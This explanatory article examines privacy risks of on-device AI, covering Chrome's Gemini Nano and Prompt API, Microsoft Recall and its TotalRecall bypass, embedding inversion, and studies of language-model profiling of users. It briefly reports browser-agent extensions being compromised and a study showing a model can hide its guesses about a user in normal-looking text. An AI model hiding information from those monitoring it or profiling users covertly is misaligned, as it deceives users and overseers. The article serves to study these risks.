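Chrome 147 displayed an "AI Mode" button in the address bar, but it did not use the model on the disk. Hanff found that everything a user typed into AI Mode went to Google's servers, while the features that used Gemini Nano, such as writing help and suggestions for grouping tabs, were in menus that people rarely open.

Hanff considers this misleading because a user who knows that Chrome has installed a local model may assume that AI Mode, the most visible AI button, uses it. That seems plausible, but someone who has never heard of the model has less reason to expect privacy from AI Mode, since text typed into the address bar often goes to a search engine anyway. Hanff didn't survey users, so it is unclear how many make this mistake.

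The settings may confuse users more than the button does, because turning off on-device AI doesn't turn off AI Mode. A user who removes the local model to protect her privacy loses features that can work on her computer, while AI Mode still sends her questions to Google.

### What scam warnings send to Google

In May 2026 Hanff reported, in *Google quietly removes on device AI privacy claim*, that Google had deleted the phrase "without sending your data to Google servers" from Chrome's description of its on-device AI. He suggested that the claim had been false, that Google was about to change how the feature worked, or that its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the promise.

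The scam warnings suggest a less dramatic version of the first explanation. Google described how they work when it introduced them in May 2025:

1. A web page does something typical of fake technical-support sites, such as trying to lock the keyboard.
2. Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, which extracts warning signs, including what the page seems to be trying to do.
3. Chrome sends these signs to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites.
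4. Safe Browsing decides whether Chrome should show a warning.

Google said that Chrome sends the signs only for users who have chosen Enhanced Protection, a setting that already shares more browsing data with the company. For those users, the model runs locally, but Chrome sends some of its conclusions to Google. These conclusions about a suspicious page reveal much less than a copy of someone's email would, but they can still show Google that the user visited the page. The old description was too broad for these users, which may be why Google removed the phrase, though the change doesn't prove it.

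### What websites can do with the model

Since Chrome 148, released in May 2026, websites can also use Gemini Nano through the Prompt API, a programming interface. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* (2026), a developer's introduction, explains that a page first checks whether the model is available, then opens a session and sends a prompt. If the model isn't on the computer yet, the user has to interact with the page before the download can start. Once the model is downloaded, pages can use it without another click, according to *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a study of how attackers could misuse the browser's model.

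Chrome doesn't tell the user when it installs Gemini Nano. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns that any site with an encrypted connection can run the model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. By contrast, a site needs the user's permission to use the camera.

Through the interface, a website can give the model only what the page already has, such as its own text and whatever the visitor types or uploads. It can't read other tabs or the user's other files. A shop could use Gemini Nano to sort visitors' support messages by mood or apparent income, without paying a cloud provider, and send only the label to its server. A medical site could use the model to explain a form without receiving the patient's answers. Visitors can't easily tell which of these a page is doing.

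Browser extensions can be riskier because many have permission to read every page the user opens. Mint Security built two test extensions that acted as small browser agents using Gemini Nano. The model often strayed from its task, but the company concluded that this didn't protect users from compromise.

Future versions of the interface may not guarantee local processing. In August 2025 the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for web standards, discussed what the specification should require. One reviewer wanted to let browsers run the model in the cloud if they could provide the same privacy, according to the group's notes on the *Prompt API*. Apple and Google make similar privacy claims about their protected servers, but a website's visitors could not easily check such a claim.

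### Recognising a device by its model

A website can check whether the model is available, which indicates a fairly powerful computer because Chrome's requirements include a capable graphics chip or at least 16 GB of memory. Sites can combine many such details into a *fingerprint*, which may let them recognise a device even if its owner deletes her cookies.

Availability alone is a weak identifier. By DataDome's figures, a positive answer narrows the field to about 1 visitor in 25, which is equivalent to halving it fewer than five times. Picking out one device among 3.5 billion requires about 32 halvings. Much of what a positive answer reveals is also redundant, because browsers already disclose details about the processor and graphics chip.

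The model's speed can also reveal information about a device's chip. DataDome suggests asking the model to count from 1 to 20, then measuring the delay before the first piece of the answer and the speed of the rest. Different chips produce different timings, which are hard to fake. DataDome found the timings fairly stable on the same hardware but calls the method highly experimental, because heat and other programs can affect the results. The company sells bot detection, so it has an interest in making the technique sound useful.

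DataDome recommends looking more closely at visitors whose computers seem powerful enough to run the summarising feature but report that it is unavailable. People who remove the model or turn off on-device AI for privacy reasons might therefore look suspicious.

There is some evidence that websites have started using the interface to track people. Hanff wrote on 7 October 2026 that around 30% of 100 leading English-language content sites used it for fingerprinting, Google advertising or both, without the consent EU law requires. In his short post, he doesn't explain how he distinguished tracking from an ordinary check that a feature will work, or how many sites fell into each group. The claim is worth testing, and another researcher could do so by visiting the same sites and recording what their code does with the interface's response.

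### A capability that Google can redirect

Chrome could read every page it displayed, including webmail, long before it had a language model, and Google could already change the browser remotely. Gemini Nano lets Chrome also interpret those pages on the user's computer. If a government wanted to require scanning, the model would already be installed.

Hanff's logs show that such a change can take effect with little action from the user. Google's servers send Chrome flags that turn on features for a particular profile, and the download began after one of these flags made his profile eligible. Google could use the same method to start a feature that classifies the pages people read, though Hanff found no sign that it had done so.

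Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing, because most of Chrome's code is public. DataDome found the model's hardware requirements by reading the code. But Google can turn on a feature for a small share of users at a time, so a researcher who sees nothing unusual in her own copy of Chrome can't be sure that other copies behave the same way.

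## Microsoft Recall

Recall, a Windows 11 feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, works continuously once the owner turns it on, whereas Gemini Nano in Chrome runs only when a feature or a website uses it. Recall runs entirely on the PC, where it takes a screenshot every few seconds, reads the text in it and adds that text to a searchable index. For example, the owner can ask for the Korean restaurant a friend mentioned and see the message again.

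Recall creates a record that didn't exist before, whereas a local chatbot replaces one that a provider would otherwise have kept. Keeping Recall's record from Microsoft therefore avoids a new exposure but doesn't reduce an existing one. Recall's effect on privacy depends on who else can open the record.

### From screen to index

Recall runs only on "Copilot+ PCs", computers with a chip built to run AI models efficiently. It processes the screen in five steps:

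1. Windows takes a screenshot, which Microsoft calls a *snapshot*. In 2024, Microsoft gave the interval as five seconds, provided the screen had changed. Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* now describes it as every few seconds and whenever the content of the active window changes.
2. Filters try to keep out private browsing, apps and websites the owner has excluded, and content that looks like a password or card number.
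3. Text recognition extracts the words. Other models divide the screen into regions and identify what the pictures show.
4. Recall turns the text and images into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, and stores them in a "semantic index".
5. It saves the snapshot with the time, the window's title, how long the app was in use and sometimes a link back to the original page or document.

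Because Recall's index matches by meaning, a search for "goat cheese pizza" may also bring up lasagna. Recall returns snapshots rather than written answers, but a language model with access to the same archive could summarise someone's month. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah, quoted by TechSpot, already calls the archive a "comprehensive behavioral profile", though he is less sure how much AI classification Recall performs.

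The number of snapshots grows quickly. For eight hours at the computer, the upper limit is:

8 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 5 seconds = 5,760 snapshots

Recall could take up to 345,600 snapshots in 60 working days, though the real number is lower because it doesn't save a new snapshot when the screen hasn't changed. In 2024, the default storage limit was 25 GB on a PC with a 256 GB drive and 150 GB on one with a 1 TB drive. Recall deletes the oldest snapshots when it reaches the limit.

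According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall needs no internet connection to save or analyse snapshots, and Microsoft can't view them. However, Recall occasionally downloads a website's icon to display in the timeline, and Microsoft receives any snapshots that users attach to feedback about Recall.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding can have enough room to encode a short passage of text in full. A developer could therefore be making a mistake by treating it as anonymous because it looks like meaningless numbers, and protecting it less carefully than the text. A typical small embedding has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A passage of 32 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, needs only about 480 bits (15 per token). This difference alone doesn't prove that anyone can recover the passage from the embedding.

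Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed that they could in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their method works by repeated correction:

1. A language model guesses the text from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess.
3. A second model looks at the guess and at the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats this until the embeddings nearly match.

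The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. From the embeddings of clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names. It recovered fewer than a tenth of 128-token passages exactly, though the reconstructions still shared many words with the originals. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings made most reconstructions inaccurate and hardly affected search.

The attacker also needed the embedding model the victim had used, to test guesses and train the correcting model. Later work loosened these requirements. In 2025, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov recovered the main content of texts without training a new attack for each embedding model. The same year, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one, and could then infer sensitive facts about the documents.

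Recall encrypts its embeddings, which Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) acknowledges may refer to private information. A thief who got past the encryption would have little need to reconstruct content from the embeddings, because Recall also stores the screenshots and the text extracted from them. Research on such reconstruction matters more for other local search tools, which may leave embeddings unencrypted or keep them after the user deletes the original file.

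### The first version

Microsoft presented Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June. Brinkmann (2024), in *TotalRecall*, reported that it was on by default and that users could turn it off only after setting up the PC. Microsoft described the snapshots as encrypted, but it used only disk encryption, which does not stop malware from reading them once the owner has logged in.

Researchers who obtained early copies found that Recall stored the extracted text in an ordinary database that any program running under the owner's account could read. In early June Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that copied the database and displayed its contents. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," he said in *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows’ New Recall*. Recall also did little or nothing to remove sensitive information, according to *Microsoft is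 reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*.

On 7 June Microsoft promised to turn Recall off by default, encrypt the index and require a login through Windows Hello, which recognises the owner's face or fingerprint. Six days later it withdrew the general release and limited Recall to volunteer testers (Microsoft, *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). Outsiders were able to find the problem before any customer received the feature because the data was on computers they could examine. A similar mistake on a company's servers could have stayed hidden for much longer.

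### The redesign

In September 2024 Microsoft described a new design for Recall that uses a *secure enclave*, an area of memory that a hypervisor isolates from the rest of Windows. Google's AISeal also uses a hypervisor for isolation. Recall decrypts and searches snapshots inside the enclave, and the encryption keys depend on the PC's security chip and the owner's Windows Hello identity. Even an administrator's account should be unable to read another user's history.

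| | Version announced in May 2024 | Redesigned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At setup | On by default | Off unless the user opts in |
| Text and index | Readable by any program running as the owner | Encrypted, with keys usable only in the enclave |
| Opening the history | Ordinary Windows login | Additional Windows Hello login, which expires |
| Passwords and card numbers | Little or no filtering | Filter on by default |
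| Removal | Owner can stop snapshots | Owner can also uninstall Recall |

Microsoft's security staff spent months trying to break the new design, and the company hired an outside firm to test it. After another round of testing with volunteers, Microsoft released Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, though not yet in Europe. That month, the University of Pennsylvania's security office warned of "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and advised administrators to disable the feature (GeekWire, 2026).

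### TotalRecall Reloaded

Hagenah returned to Recall in 2026 and found that the encryption and the enclave held. He describes the enclave as "rock solid" in iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The weakness was in the program that displays the timeline. That program runs outside the enclave and has to receive readable snapshots to show them to the owner.

His new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, runs as an ordinary program under the owner's account. It waits until the owner logs in to Recall, then runs its own code inside the display program and requests snapshots the way the timeline does. The enclave decrypts the snapshots and returns them with the extracted text and the details about each window. The tool doesn't need administrator rights or a flaw in the core of Windows.

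Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with source code. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, replying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall".

Microsoft has a reasonable argument. Its 2024 description of Recall lists the display program among the "untrusted" parts outside the enclave. Malware running under the owner's account can already open her documents and saved chats and take screenshots. If such access counts as a vulnerability in Recall, much other Windows software has the same one.

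But in the same description, Microsoft said that the login expires partly to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with the user, which is what Hagenah's tool does. He says the tool can also get around the time limit by repeatedly requesting data. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early." Microsoft may not have broken its promise, since it said "restricts" rather than "prevents", but few customers would have expected a program with no special rights to copy the whole archive.

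Microsoft could also protect the program that displays the snapshots. The service that passes snapshots from the enclave to this program already runs as a protected process, which makes it hard for other programs to interfere with it, but the display program lacks comparable protection. If Microsoft added it, malware could still capture the screen while the owner scrolls through her history, but it would get only the snapshots she looked at.

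Recall can expose far more to malware than the malware could capture by taking its own screenshots. Malware that takes a screenshot every five seconds collects at most 720 in its first hour. On a PC with three months of Recall history, it could also collect hundreds of thousands taken before it arrived. Email and browser history also record past activity, but Recall adds things the user never meant to keep, such as a document she opened once or a message that has since disappeared.

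According to iTnews, Hagenah also found that, without logging in to Recall, he could extract screenshots and some metadata, and could delete Recall's data from a standard account. The first finding is harder for Microsoft to defend, because the company promised in 2024 that snapshots would be available "only after you authenticate". It isn't clear whether Microsoft's ruling of 3 April covered either finding.

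The tool is strong evidence that the attack works, because it is public and Microsoft disputes only what to call the behaviour. There is much less evidence that criminals use it. GeekWire reports that malicious hackers already have code for stealing Recall's snapshots, but names no victim or malware sample.

### What the filters miss

Recall has a filter meant to keep sensitive details such as passwords and card numbers out of its history, which would limit the damage from a theft. The filter uses the same software libraries as Purview, a Microsoft product that helps companies prevent data leaks. Microsoft promises only that the filter "helps reduce" how often Recall stores such details.

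The journalist Avram Piltch tested a preview version for Tom's Hardware in December 2024. The filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops. It failed when he typed a card number and a password into Notepad, filled in a loan application with a Social Security number, and made a simple web page with a card form. He repeated the tests for The Register in August 2025, after the general release, and still got mixed results. The filter was better at recognising passwords when a word such as "password" appeared beside them.

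One reporter ran these trials, so they don't establish an error rate, but they suggest that the filter relies heavily on context. Even a perfect filter of this kind would miss most private material, because a message about a miscarriage or an affair contains no number for it to detect.

Owners can exclude websites from Recall's snapshots, but only in supported browsers. Parts of an excluded site can still appear in a snapshot, for example when another page embeds the site's content or the browser's history shows its name. Excluding the browser is more reliable, but it removes one of the main reasons to use Recall.

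### People who never opted in

Recall requires the consent of the PC's owner but not of the people who write to her. If a friend sends her a message set to disappear after an hour and she reads it on a PC running Recall, a snapshot may keep the text for months. Snapshots can also keep a face on a video call or a medical report that a relative shows through screen sharing. Some of Microsoft's own early testers chose to exclude messaging apps and Teams calls, but the people they were talking to could not make that choice.

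The friend shared the message on the understanding that it would vanish. In Nissenbaum's terms, Recall breaks that norm by keeping a copy, even if nobody else ever opens the archive. European data-protection law does little to protect her because it exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes. The exemption wouldn't cover a doctor or a company whose PC captured the same message.

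App developers have therefore started blocking Recall themselves. In May 2025 the encrypted messenger Signal turned on a "screen security" setting by default in its Windows 11 app. The setting marks Signal's window as copyright-protected video, which Windows does not capture, so the window appears blank in Recall's screenshots. Signal said it used this workaround because Microsoft gave developers no proper way to keep an app out of Recall. The setting can interfere with screen readers and other accessibility software, so users can turn it off.

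Two months later the browser Brave began marking all of its tabs as private in Windows, which keeps them out of Recall unless the user changes the setting. Such defaults protect correspondents better than any setting in Recall does, because the owner has to deliberately turn them off. But a sender's message is safe only if the recipient reads it in an app that blocks capture and has left the protection on, and the sender can't check either.

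### A partner, an employer or the police

Someone who shares a home with the owner may be able to open the history without hacking. Setting up Recall requires a face or fingerprint, but Recall then accepts the owner's PIN as a fallback, so a broken sensor doesn't lock her out. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported in April 2025 that the PIN alone was enough to open Recall on his test PC. Many people know their partner's PIN or could learn it by watching.

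An abusive partner could learn more from an unlocked laptop with Recall than from one without it. Searching Recall for "lawyer" or the name of a shelter takes seconds and may turn up messages the victim has deleted. Private browsing in most browsers keeps a web search out of Recall, but Recall can still capture the email confirming an appointment. Deleting snapshots leaves a gap in the timeline, which the partner might notice.

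Recall is less suited to a partner's secret, remote monitoring than software built for that purpose, because it shows an icon in the taskbar when it is saving snapshots and doesn't transmit them to anyone. The greater danger is to someone who turned Recall on for her own convenience and lives with a person who can make her unlock it.

Microsoft has given employers less power over Recall than over most software on work computers. Assured, a Swedish security company, quotes Microsoft's explanation that the feature is off by default on commercial devices and that the employer must allow it before workers can opt in. An administrator can forbid snapshots but can't switch them on for someone else or read another user's snapshots. These defaults are unusually good, but they can't prevent a manager from asking an employee to open the timeline during an investigation, or a court from demanding relevant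 snapshots as evidence.

The redesign also made Recall harder for police to search. Under the original design, a laboratory that had unlocked the disk could have read the database. Now it also needs the owner's Windows Hello login, which can be a fingerprint, and US appeals courts disagree on whether police can force someone to use one. A federal appeals court in California allowed this for a phone in *United States v. Payne* (2024), but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *United States v. Brown* (2025) that the forced unlocking amounted to testimony.

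An investigator who gains access to Recall's snapshots may find evidence that no other source has kept, including what a suspect read and when. This evidence needs careful interpretation because a snapshot proves what was on the screen but not who was looking at it. Gaps in the snapshots are also hard to interpret if, as Hagenah found, any program running under a standard account can delete the data.

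### How many PCs, and what might come next

Recall's small reach limits all of these risks. GeekWire estimated in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. Microsoft had announced a billion Windows 11 users that January, so the number of capable PCs was probably below 100 million. Microsoft hasn't published how many owners of these PCs have opted in.

Microsoft may be developing an alternative to Recall. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an unreleased app, also known as Context Vault, that journalists found through an unlisted page in Microsoft's app store. Users choose which web pages, files, recordings or pieces of text to keep, and can then search them or ask an AI model about them. Unlike Recall, the app doesn't take screenshots automatically. Microsoft hasn't announced it, and there is no evidence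 that it will replace Recall.

If Recall saved only the items a user chose, it would avoid most of the problems with passwords, disappearing messages and forgotten browsing. People who message that user would still have no say in what is saved, but the user would at least have to save their messages deliberately.

However, the app would give up Recall's main protection. According to WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026), it works with cloud models, and outside services such as ChatGPT and Claude can connect to the saved material. How the cloud models would handle personal data is unclear, and Microsoft has only considered encryption and a Windows Hello login. Since the app needs no special chip, it could run on the 90% of Windows 11 PCs that can't run Recall. It would collect much less about each person than Recall does, but more companies could receive that data.

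In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Computer History, which records what ChatGPT users do on their Macs. WinFuture's *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (2026) reports that the feature stores this data unencrypted on the device, the same weakness that forced Microsoft to withdraw Recall two years earlier.

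## Profiling people from the data on their phones

Recall has to build an archive before anyone can search it, but most phones already hold years of photos, appointments and contacts. Many apps have the owner's permission to read some of this data. An app with calendar access could always copy the entry "Dr Osei, 9:00". With a language model, it might also work out why the owner is seeing Dr Osei, and do the same for millions of other users. Inferring traits such as health, income or politics from data about a person is called *profiling*.

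Several studies have measured how well language models profile people. Most used models far too large to run on a phone, so their results are better evidence of what a company can do with data it uploads than of what an app can do without uploading anything.

### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study to measure how well language models infer personal traits from ordinary text. The researchers gave nine models 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for eight of each user's traits. In one illustration, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for that traffic manoeuvre.

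GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It guessed sex most accurately and income least accurately.

| Trait | GPT-4's first guess correct |
| --- | --- |
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

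The model cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. A commercial anonymisation tool that deleted names, places and dates gave limited protection, because GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right.

"Right" here means that GPT-4's guess matched the one the researchers made from reading the same comments. They counted only the labels they were fairly certain of and chose forums where people tend to mention personal details. Both choices probably raised the scores.

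*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) checked two traits more reliably, because the 208 Reddit users in one of its tests had stated their own age and sex in their profiles. After the researchers filtered out comments that gave the answer away, their system, which uses GPT-4o, correctly inferred sex for 88.5% of users and age for 80.8%. The high scores in the earlier study were therefore not just a product of its labels.

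The system typically based a guess on about 3% of a person's comments. Given only those comments, GPT-4o still got 51.9% of the traits right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of randomly chosen comments. A profiler can thus infer many of a person's traits from a few well-chosen comments, although GPT-4o had to process the whole history to find them.

### The Priva-See experiment

Reddit comments are public, whereas a calendar or photo library is usually not. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app called Priva-See to find out what a company could infer from the permissions people commonly give to social media apps. It worked like this:

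1. The app collected up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favoured photos that were likely to be revealing, such as screenshots, pictures taken far from home and anything in a folder with a name like "private".
2. It uploaded this data to a secure university computing cluster, where a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read the text and another with 90 billion looked at the photos.
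3. The models guessed at sensitive matters such as politics, relationships and medical diagnoses, and gave a reason for each guess.
4. A further step picked the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.
5. The participant rated the five guesses on the phone, and the system deleted the data.

The participants were 465 US adults, who received $15 each. They rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

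Some of the correct guesses were about very private matters. The model inferred from a calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" that the user had ADHD. A contact at a children's genetics clinic led it to infer that the user or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. About 8.5% of all guesses concerned medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.4% politics.

Many of these guesses needed little deduction. A search for drug names would have found the Concerta entry, and in another case the model read an insurance policy number off a photo. But to search this way, a programmer would have to list every drug and clinic in advance, while the language model needed only a general instruction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models make profiling easy than that they find things a human reader would miss.

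Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about people's age group and gender. The comparison favors Priva-See because the brokers had to answer the same question about everyone, whereas Priva-See chose its five best guesses for each person and could word them vaguely. Nearly a quarter of the guesses were about "you or someone close to you", which is much easier to get right than a claim about one person. A fairer test would have asked the models the same questions about every participant.

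### Wrong guesses and other people's secrets

The study reports accuracy by the kind of evidence the model cited, but not by the type of trait. Guesses based on area codes were accurate 62.3% of the time, followed by those based on the calendar or reminders (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) and screenshots (52.9%).

Wrong assumptions about income accounted for a third of the errors, which fits GPT-4's poor score on income in the Reddit study. The models tended to infer that someone in a rich neighbourhood was rich. This mistake may be less common in the general population, because an unusually large share of the study's participants had low incomes.

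Another 11.9% of the errors attributed a fact to the wrong person. For example, Priva-See inferred that a participant owned or rode a horse, but the person in the photos was the participant's daughter. Such an inference is still useful to a company that sells riding lessons. It would be more harmful if an insurer relied on it, or if it concerned an illness.

Some correct guesses exposed people who had never installed the app. A calendar entry with a woman's name and the word "ultrasound" revealed that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. About 9.6% of the guesses concerned family or relationships, and 2.3% included the name of the user, a friend or a relative.

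Participants became less willing to share their data after seeing the guesses. Both before and after, they said how comfortable they would be giving each permission to a social media company. The estimated odds of a more comfortable answer fell by about two-thirds for photos, by half for the calendar and location, and by 40% for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. At the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions.

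People stated these intentions minutes after an unsettling demonstration, and the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that anyone later changed a setting. Radway and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. But exaggeration doesn't explain as easily why participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses and only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Part of the reason is that many accurate guesses were about things they didn't consider private.

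### Models small enough for a phone

Radway and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a large advertising company has more data and computing power than a university. That is reasonable for a company that uploads the data, but it may not hold for profiling done on the phone itself, because Priva-See's models are far too large to run there.

The best evidence on phone-sized models comes from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), which proposes ways to protect text from profiling. To measure the protection, the researchers first tested several models on unprotected synthetic comments that Staab and colleagues had released.

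| Model | Parameters | Traits guessed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | – | About 13.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 71.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter model, the same size as the smaller of Apple's two on-device models, guessed about three-quarters as many traits as GPT-4o. It did almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter model and far better than the 1-billion-parameter one. A phone's model therefore seems large enough to be useful to a profiler, though it is clearly not as good as a server's.

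Two other studies support parts of this picture. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 68% to 70% for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 82% to 84% for models with 70 billion or slightly more. It scored the answers differently, so its figures can be compared only with each other. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models usually did better within a family but not across families. For instance, Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters beat Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so current models that run on phones may well do better than the table suggests.

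A small model could also use data other than text. In *LLMApp* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model predicted people's app use from a compressed record of their habits, and the researchers argue that such a system could run on local hardware. Photos are probably harder for a small model to use. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) combined vision and language models to profile people from their photo collections, and warns that this can expose abstract traits that people don't realise are visible. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) examines profiling from everyday videos and lists app providers among those with a motive to do it.

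Nobody appears to have repeated the Priva-See experiment with a model that runs on the participants' phones. The argument that local models will increase profiling therefore relies on good results from large models using data from real phones and decent results from small models using synthetic text.

### Sending conclusions instead of photos

An app that profiles people on a server has to upload their data first. An app with a local model could analyse everything it has permission to read and send out only what it concluded. For a library of 10,000 photos, the difference is enormous:

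10,000 photos × 3 MB = 30 GB

one page of inferred traits ≈ 1 KB

30 GB ÷ 1 KB = 30 million

Over a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the photos would take almost seven hours to send, and the page of traits would take less than a thousandth of a second. The owner might notice the photo upload on her phone bill or in her battery statistics, but the page would not stand out among the app's ordinary messages. Even someone who could read those messages might miss the traits. *Synthesis Smuggling* (2026) shows that a model can hide its guess about a user's age or gender in text that looks normal.

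The figure of 30 million exaggerates the advantage of local inference for an app that is selective or mainly wants text. Priva-See needed only ten compressed photos. A calendar with 5,000 entries of about 100 bytes each is 500 KB, which is smaller than one photo, and sending it would be hardly more noticeable than sending the conclusions. Local inference helps most when someone wants to search a whole photo library without attracting attention.

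Running the model locally also moves the computing to the phone of the person whose data the app analyses. Priva-See took 2.73 minutes per person on a cluster with eight high-end Nvidia chips. At that rate, profiling a million people one after another would take more than five years, so a company would need many such clusters. With a local model, each phone analyses its owner's data and uses its own battery to do so. The app can use the phone's built-in model instead of downloading several gigabytes, which might look suspicious.

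Limits on the built-in models, however, would slow an app that tried to analyze a whole photo library. According to Google's 2025 developer documentation, an app could use Gemini Nano only while it was on the screen, and each app had a quota. If a phone needed five seconds per photo, 10,000 photos would take nearly 14 hours, so the app would have to work through them in small batches over weeks or supply its own model.

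### Permissions, app review and the law

Running a language model on a phone doesn't give an app access to any additional data. Android and iOS isolate apps from one another and require the user's permission before an app can read photos, contacts, the calendar or the location. Users can also share selected photos instead of their whole library.

As with assistants, however, permissions don't control what an app infers from the data. Apple requires developers to give a reason in the permission request, while Android doesn't. Radway and colleagues point out that these reasons mostly describe the benefits of sharing data, and recommend that the request also warn users about what an app could infer.

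App store rules also cover what apps infer from data. Apple doesn't require developers to disclose data that stays on the device, but if an app derives something from that data and sends it elsewhere, the developer has to consider whether to disclose the result. Apple's review guidelines also forbid apps to secretly build user profiles from the data they collect. Radway and colleagues note that Apple's separate policy for its on-device model doesn't explicitly ban extracting sensitive information about users. As written, the guideline against secret profiling fills much of that gap.

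Enforcing the rules is harder, because neither Apple nor Google can see what a developer does on its own servers. Local inference is easier for reviewers to check, because a prompt to guess someone's religion has to reach the phone, where a researcher could find it. However, a dishonest developer could send the prompt after the app had passed review.

European law clearly covers inferences. As Staab and colleagues note, the General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes a guess about a user's health even if the guess is wrong. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly can get the same strict protection as data that states it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, stated in its 2024 guidelines that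 the ePrivacy rule Hanff invoked against Chrome can apply when software produces information on the device and then sends it back. In California, the attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's inferences about consumers can count as their personal information.

The counterargument is therefore right that companies can't avoid the law by sending a kilobyte of conclusions instead of raw data. But a regulator has to discover the profiling before it can act, and that is already slow when companies move raw data in bulk. By the time the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the location broker Gravy Analytics in December 2024, the company's data covered roughly a billion devices. Within weeks, news broke that hackers had stolen terabytes of it.

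### Keeping or blurring the conclusions

The same technology can also reduce profiling if the conclusions stay on the phone. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a server drafts an answer without seeing the user's profile, and a model on the user's device then adapts the draft using the profile. When the server had the full profile, an attacker could infer every trait the researchers tested. With the question alone, the attacker was right 55% of the time, and the new system revealed only slightly more. This is a real improvement, but people still reveal a lot about themselves through their questions.

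A company that only wants totals can have each phone blur its answer before sending it. Suppose an app maker wants to know how many of its users are pregnant. Each phone flips a virtual coin. If it lands on heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands on tails, the phone flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. When a share *p* of the users is pregnant, the expected share of "yes" reports is:

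share of "yes" = ½ × *p* + ¼

If 30% of the phones report "yes", the company can estimate that 10% of its users are pregnant. But a "yes" from one phone raises the chance that its user is pregnant only from 10% to 25%, so she can plausibly deny being pregnant.

This method, called randomised response, is the simplest form of *local differential privacy*. Google began using a more elaborate version in Chrome in 2014, and Apple followed on its devices in 2016. In 2025 Apple applied the idea to its AI features. If an owner shares analytics, the phone compares artificial messages with a sample of the owner's real emails and sends Apple a noisy report of which artificial message is the closest match.

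The protection weakens if a phone answers the same question repeatedly with fresh coin flips, because the noise averages out. Researchers measure the possible loss of privacy with a number called epsilon. The coin example has an epsilon of about 1.1, so either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of user as from the other. When outside researchers examined Apple's system on Macs in 2017, they found that a single report had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but one day's reports could add up to 16. At 16 the ratio can be almost 9 million, which guarantees practically no privacy. Noise is no use to a company that wants to know about a particular person, so an advertiser or insurer has little reason to add it voluntarily.

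### Google's FLoC and Topics

Chrome had a system for profiling people on their own devices years before it had a language model. Google wanted to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. In March 2021, it started testing Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC, on a small share of Chrome users in ten countries without asking them.

FLoC computed a group number from the sites a person had visited in the past week, so that people with similar browsing histories got the same number. There were more than 33,000 groups, each with at least 2,000 people. Websites could read a person's group number but not their browsing history.

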